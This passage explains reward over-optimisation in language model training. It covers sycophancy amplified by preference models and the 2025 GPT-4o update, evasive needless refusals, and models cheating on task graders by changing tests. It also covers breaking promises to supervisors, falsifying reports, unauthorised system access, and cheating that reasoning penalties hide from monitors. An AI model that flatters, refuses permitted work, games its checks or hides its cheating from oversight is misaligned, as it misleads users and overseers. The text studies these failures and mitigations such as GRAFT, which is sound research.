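Sycophancy therefore falls as long as sycophantic replies score lower on average than other replies. But optimisation also raises the average score of sycophantic replies by favouring the best-scoring ones. Suppose half of the reference model's replies are truthful and score 1, 45% are clumsy flattery scoring 0, and 5% are convincing flattery scoring 3. The optimal model is sycophantic 45% of the time with β = 2, 52% with β = 1 and 85% with β = 0.5. As optimisation gets stronger, sycophancy first falls from 50% because clumsy flattery becomes rarer, then rises because convincing flattery becomes more common.

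*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same problem for both KL-penalised training and best-of-n. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### When convincing flattery outranks the truth

Sharma and colleagues also tested how Claude 2's preference model scores convincing sycophantic replies. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each, they generated 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one that another preference model scored highest. Claude 2's preference model scored these replies above a plain correction 95% of the time.

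That figure exaggerates the problem, because the plain corrections gave no explanation and the sycophantic replies were persuasive and well written. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the preference model scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more comparisons from similar workers might therefore not correct the preference model.

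A further experiment separates the policy's failures from the preference model's. The researchers instructed the policy to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception and selected one. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's preference model selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. For about 25% of these misconceptions, none of the 4,096 replies was truthful, so even an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful reply would have selected a sycophantic one. For roughly another half, the policy had written at least one truthful reply, but the preference model ranked a sycophantic one higher.

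Adding an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers made the preference model select less sycophantic replies. The model evidently had some information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully use.

Other reward models may not have the same bias. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) used best-of-n with the open reward model Starling-RM and found no increase in sycophantic feedback. Reinforcement learning against Starling-RM seemed to raise sycophancy only slightly. This may be because Starling-RM learned from an AI system's preferences instead of people's, although that system was itself prone to sycophancy. The paper also subtracted a penalty from the reward score when a simple classifier detected signs of sycophancy inside the reward model. Selecting with the adjusted score reduced sycophancy more than selecting with the original score.

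### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that Lambert uses as his example of over-optimisation is the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

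When a reward is a weighted average of several signals, changing the weights can reverse a ranking even if no individual signal changes. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 points below an honest one, and user ratings score it 0.6 points above. Once user ratings have more than 40% of the weight, the flattering reply gets the higher combined score, and training favours it even though the main signal still ranks the two replies correctly.

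OpenAI's account implies that flattering replies scored high on the combined reward, but it includes no scores for individual replies. OpenAI is also cautious about the causes and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Testing missed the problem partly because some of the tests relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well on such a test, just as it did on the reward. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

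The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over behavioural problems even when user tests looked good.

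### Harmful compliance under helpfulness training

A reward model trained only on helpfulness can make a policy more harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) measured this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, using 52-billion-parameter policies. They trained one policy on comparisons for helpfulness only and another on comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained two more using human comparisons for helpfulness and an AI system's judgements, based on written principles, for harmlessness.

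The researchers chose 64 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and sampled 256 replies to each prompt from saved training checkpoints of every policy. Another language model, fine-tuned on crowdworkers' ratings, predicted how harmful each reply was on a scale from 0 to 4. The average harmfulness score rose during training for the policy trained only on helpfulness and fell for the others.

The researchers picked the prompts by hand, so the averages don't show how often ordinary users would get harmful text. They also warn that the scale may be poorly calibrated, since crowdworkers graded differently. The direction of change is therefore more informative than the averages themselves.

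In another experiment in the paper, a model trained for helpfulness answered harmful prompts, then revised its own answers several times to remove anything harmful. Preference models trained on harmlessness, or on both helpfulness and harmlessness, gave each successive revision a higher average score. A preference model trained only on helpfulness gave the revisions lower scores than the original answers, so it tended to rank the harmful answer above the safer one.

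This fits the earlier finding that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness do worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons. The policy wrote harmful text because the reward model gave it higher scores. An ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons would probably make the same error, and a KL penalty would only slow the policy's shift towards harmful text.

### Evasive replies and needless refusals

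Training for harmlessness can cause the opposite problem. Anthropic's early crowdworkers picked the less harmful of two replies, which was often an empty one such as "I can't answer that". The preference model learned from these choices and gave evasive replies high scores, so the resulting policies often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable question, they could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

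For *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the reply that explained its objection when both replies were equally harmless. By this standard, the policy trained on the older human comparisons got worse late in training, even as its score on the automated harm scale kept improving. The researchers suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive, which the crowdworkers now penalised but the harm scale didn't. Whether the late training counts as progress or over-optimisation therefore depends on the standard used.

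The policies trained on AI judgements were almost never evasive, but when they were trained for too long, some of their replies to harmful prompts were too harsh and others included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues identified this as a form of Goodhart's law.

Three changes seemed to help, although the researchers judged this by reading samples, not through a controlled measurement. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used 16 different principles when labelling comparisons. They also limited the AI judge's confidence when it reasoned step by step, because it usually ended up nearly certain. Limiting each label to between 40% and 60% worked best. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, while a 99% label corresponds to 4.6. The limit therefore reduced the reward for pushing a trait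 to extremes.

Models can also refuse harmless requests, as Llama 2 did more often when Meta added safety data. If a reward model scores every refusal above every answer on a sensitive subject, needless refusals get high scores too, and further optimisation makes them more common.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier safety training had taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on the request. The new method scores the reply instead, penalising replies that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewarding safe replies for being helpful. A model asked about a chemical with both industrial and dangerous uses might explain how to store it safely but leave out instructions for causing harm.

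This gives a safe partial answer a higher reward than a bare refusal. It also makes it more important for the judge to distinguish useful detail from dangerous detail accurately. If the judge misclassifies a dangerous answer as safe, the helpfulness reward favours that answer, and training can make it more common.

### Cheating on tasks

By 2026, much of the training of leading models used task graders, which are programs or AI judges that check whether a model has completed a task. A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the work, for example by changing the test its code is supposed to pass. Training then reinforces this behaviour, just as it reinforces flattery that a reward model overrates.

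*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Whether learned cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on tasks may also affect a model's behaviour in other situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, and cites two studies as evidence. One is Anthropic's November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

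One mitigation is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that makes cheating expected or permitted, then removes it afterwards. The instruction is meant to give the model less reason to learn a general habit of acting against its developer's wishes. Højmark and colleagues say the method helps only partly and can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broader misalignment, which then reappears in particular contexts.

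Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a broader tendency they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does it, even when its user or developer wants something else. Reward hacking is a particular way of getting a high score, and a model can do it from habit, without any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may also behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

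Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that shares its developer's aims when the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set said that the grader preferred some behaviour $f$ and the developer preferred its opposite. The other set reversed the two. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the copies show the behaviour:

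$$\text{Grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{developer prefers } f)$$

Using two copies helps rule out the possible simpler explanation that documents about honesty make any model focus more on honesty, since that effect should appear in both copies.

The researchers applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

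| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards task completion did not make it dishonest. The opposite documents made it mostly honest, and that honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward.

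A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. In tests of neutral habits, such as choosing between two ways of writing a loop in code, the model also tended to follow the grader's preference more as training went on. Its tendency to follow other authorities changed much less. Separately training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to reward-hack raised the grader gap from 33 to 86 points. A similar experiment with Kimi K2.5 produced a much smaller change.

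The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so these results don't describe the released version. The effect also varied between tests, but the comparison between early and late versions is still good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking might also help explain some behaviour in newer models, but the evidence is weaker. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems after these incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also blamed operational security failures. The incidents alone don't show which part of training caused the behaviour.

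### What carries over to learned preference scores

The evidence on whether exploiting a reward spreads to other behaviour comes mainly from task graders, and its percentages don't apply to reward models trained on people's preferences. A task grader usually has a definite rule, so a model can learn that a particular trick always works. A learned preference score depends on tone, length and many other features at once, so its errors may be harder to exploit deliberately.

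*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) counts reward models among the graders that a reward-seeking model may try to please. If the reward model was trained on user ratings, trying to please it could look much like sycophancy. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) investigated whether mild behaviour of this kind leads to tampering with the reward itself.

Reward-seeking could also explain both bad text that scores high and bad text that scores low. During training, a reward-seeking policy writes whatever it expects to score high. If it later concludes that no grader is present, that motive no longer guides its replies, and it might write text the reward model would have ranked low, despite its high scores in training. Højmark and colleagues raise this kind of failure as a risk, but their experiments mostly changed what the grader was said to reward, not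 whether a grader was present.

More training against bad behaviour may not solve the problem, because a reward-seeking policy may learn only that the grader now penalises one behaviour in one setting. It is also unclear whether other fixes last. In 2026, Anthropic used automated researchers to look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, but did not test whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

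### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating. If training penalises that reasoning, it can become less informative while the cheating continues.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes one of the company's training runs in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. Among cases where the model cheated, the share in which its reasoning gave no sign of it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

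The last two percentages are shares of the cheating, not of all the model's attempts. If the 26% increase reflects an equal increase in cheating, every 100 cheats at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent cheats would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed cheats would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model cheated more.

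The penalty gave silent cheating a higher total reward than openly discussed cheating. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the training process could not see the reasoning, and there the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the affected run. That run was small and didn't contribute to a released model, so the size of the effect could differ in larger runs.

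Anthropic has made a similar mistake, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The company accidentally exposed written reasoning (also called chain of thought, or CoT) to the training signal in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. This was at least Anthropic's second such incident.

Even without such an accident, some reward-seeking doesn't show up in a model's reasoning. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to reveal reward-seeking on versions of o3, which mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted on the grader's preference in 39% to 42%.

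### GRAFT: separating cheating from useful learning

Developers commonly lower the reward when an automated monitor flags cheating. The monitor then becomes part of the proxy reward, so the policy can over-optimise against the monitor's mistakes too. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, a method that uses a monitor without changing the reward.

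GRAFT leaves a model's original parameters fixed and adds two equal sets of new ones, one for behaviour the developer wants to keep and one for behaviour to remove. Training updates both sets when a monitor finds nothing wrong with an attempt, but updates only the removable set, at double strength, when the monitor detects cheating. After training, the developer deletes the removable set.

During training, a cheat earns the same reward whether or not the monitor detects it, so the policy has no added incentive to favour cheats that the monitor misses. GRAFT also trains the part that will remain to work well alone, using separate tasks where cheating is impossible.

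In the main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor could detect only one of them. The researchers measured cheating of every kind:

| Training | Share of attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| No intervention | More than half |
| Penalty for detected cheating | About 26% |
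| GRAFT's two sets of parameters, without using the monitor | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Close to zero |

With the penalty, the model stopped using the detectable cheat entirely and switched to another. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. The third and fourth rows show that neither the monitor's penalty nor the extra parameters were enough alone.

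GRAFT didn't stop the model from cheating during training. Before the researchers deleted the removable parameters, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, cheating almost disappeared, and on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating less than GRAFT did, but matched it in a variant where only half the prompts allowed cheating.

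Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for adding unnecessary words such as "actually". The monitor missed one of these words, and a penalty led the model to use that word consistently. GRAFT avoided this problem in all six environments, though the researchers had to combine it with a penalty on the part of the model they kept. In a larger test, they fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions that included cheating. The model never cheated afterwards, even when prompts encouraged it to, and solved as many tasks as a model trained only on honest sessions.

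*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) acknowledges that it tested only small models and simple monitors. Its reinforcement-learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on single-reply tasks, and the monitors had fixed blind spots. Its method, GRAFT, also needs a monitor that detects at least some of the unwanted behaviour. A developer could try the same approach with sycophancy by sending updates from flagged replies to the removable parameters. But if the monitor had learned from the same ratings as the reward model, it might miss the most convincing flattery, and those replies would update the parameters the developer keeps.
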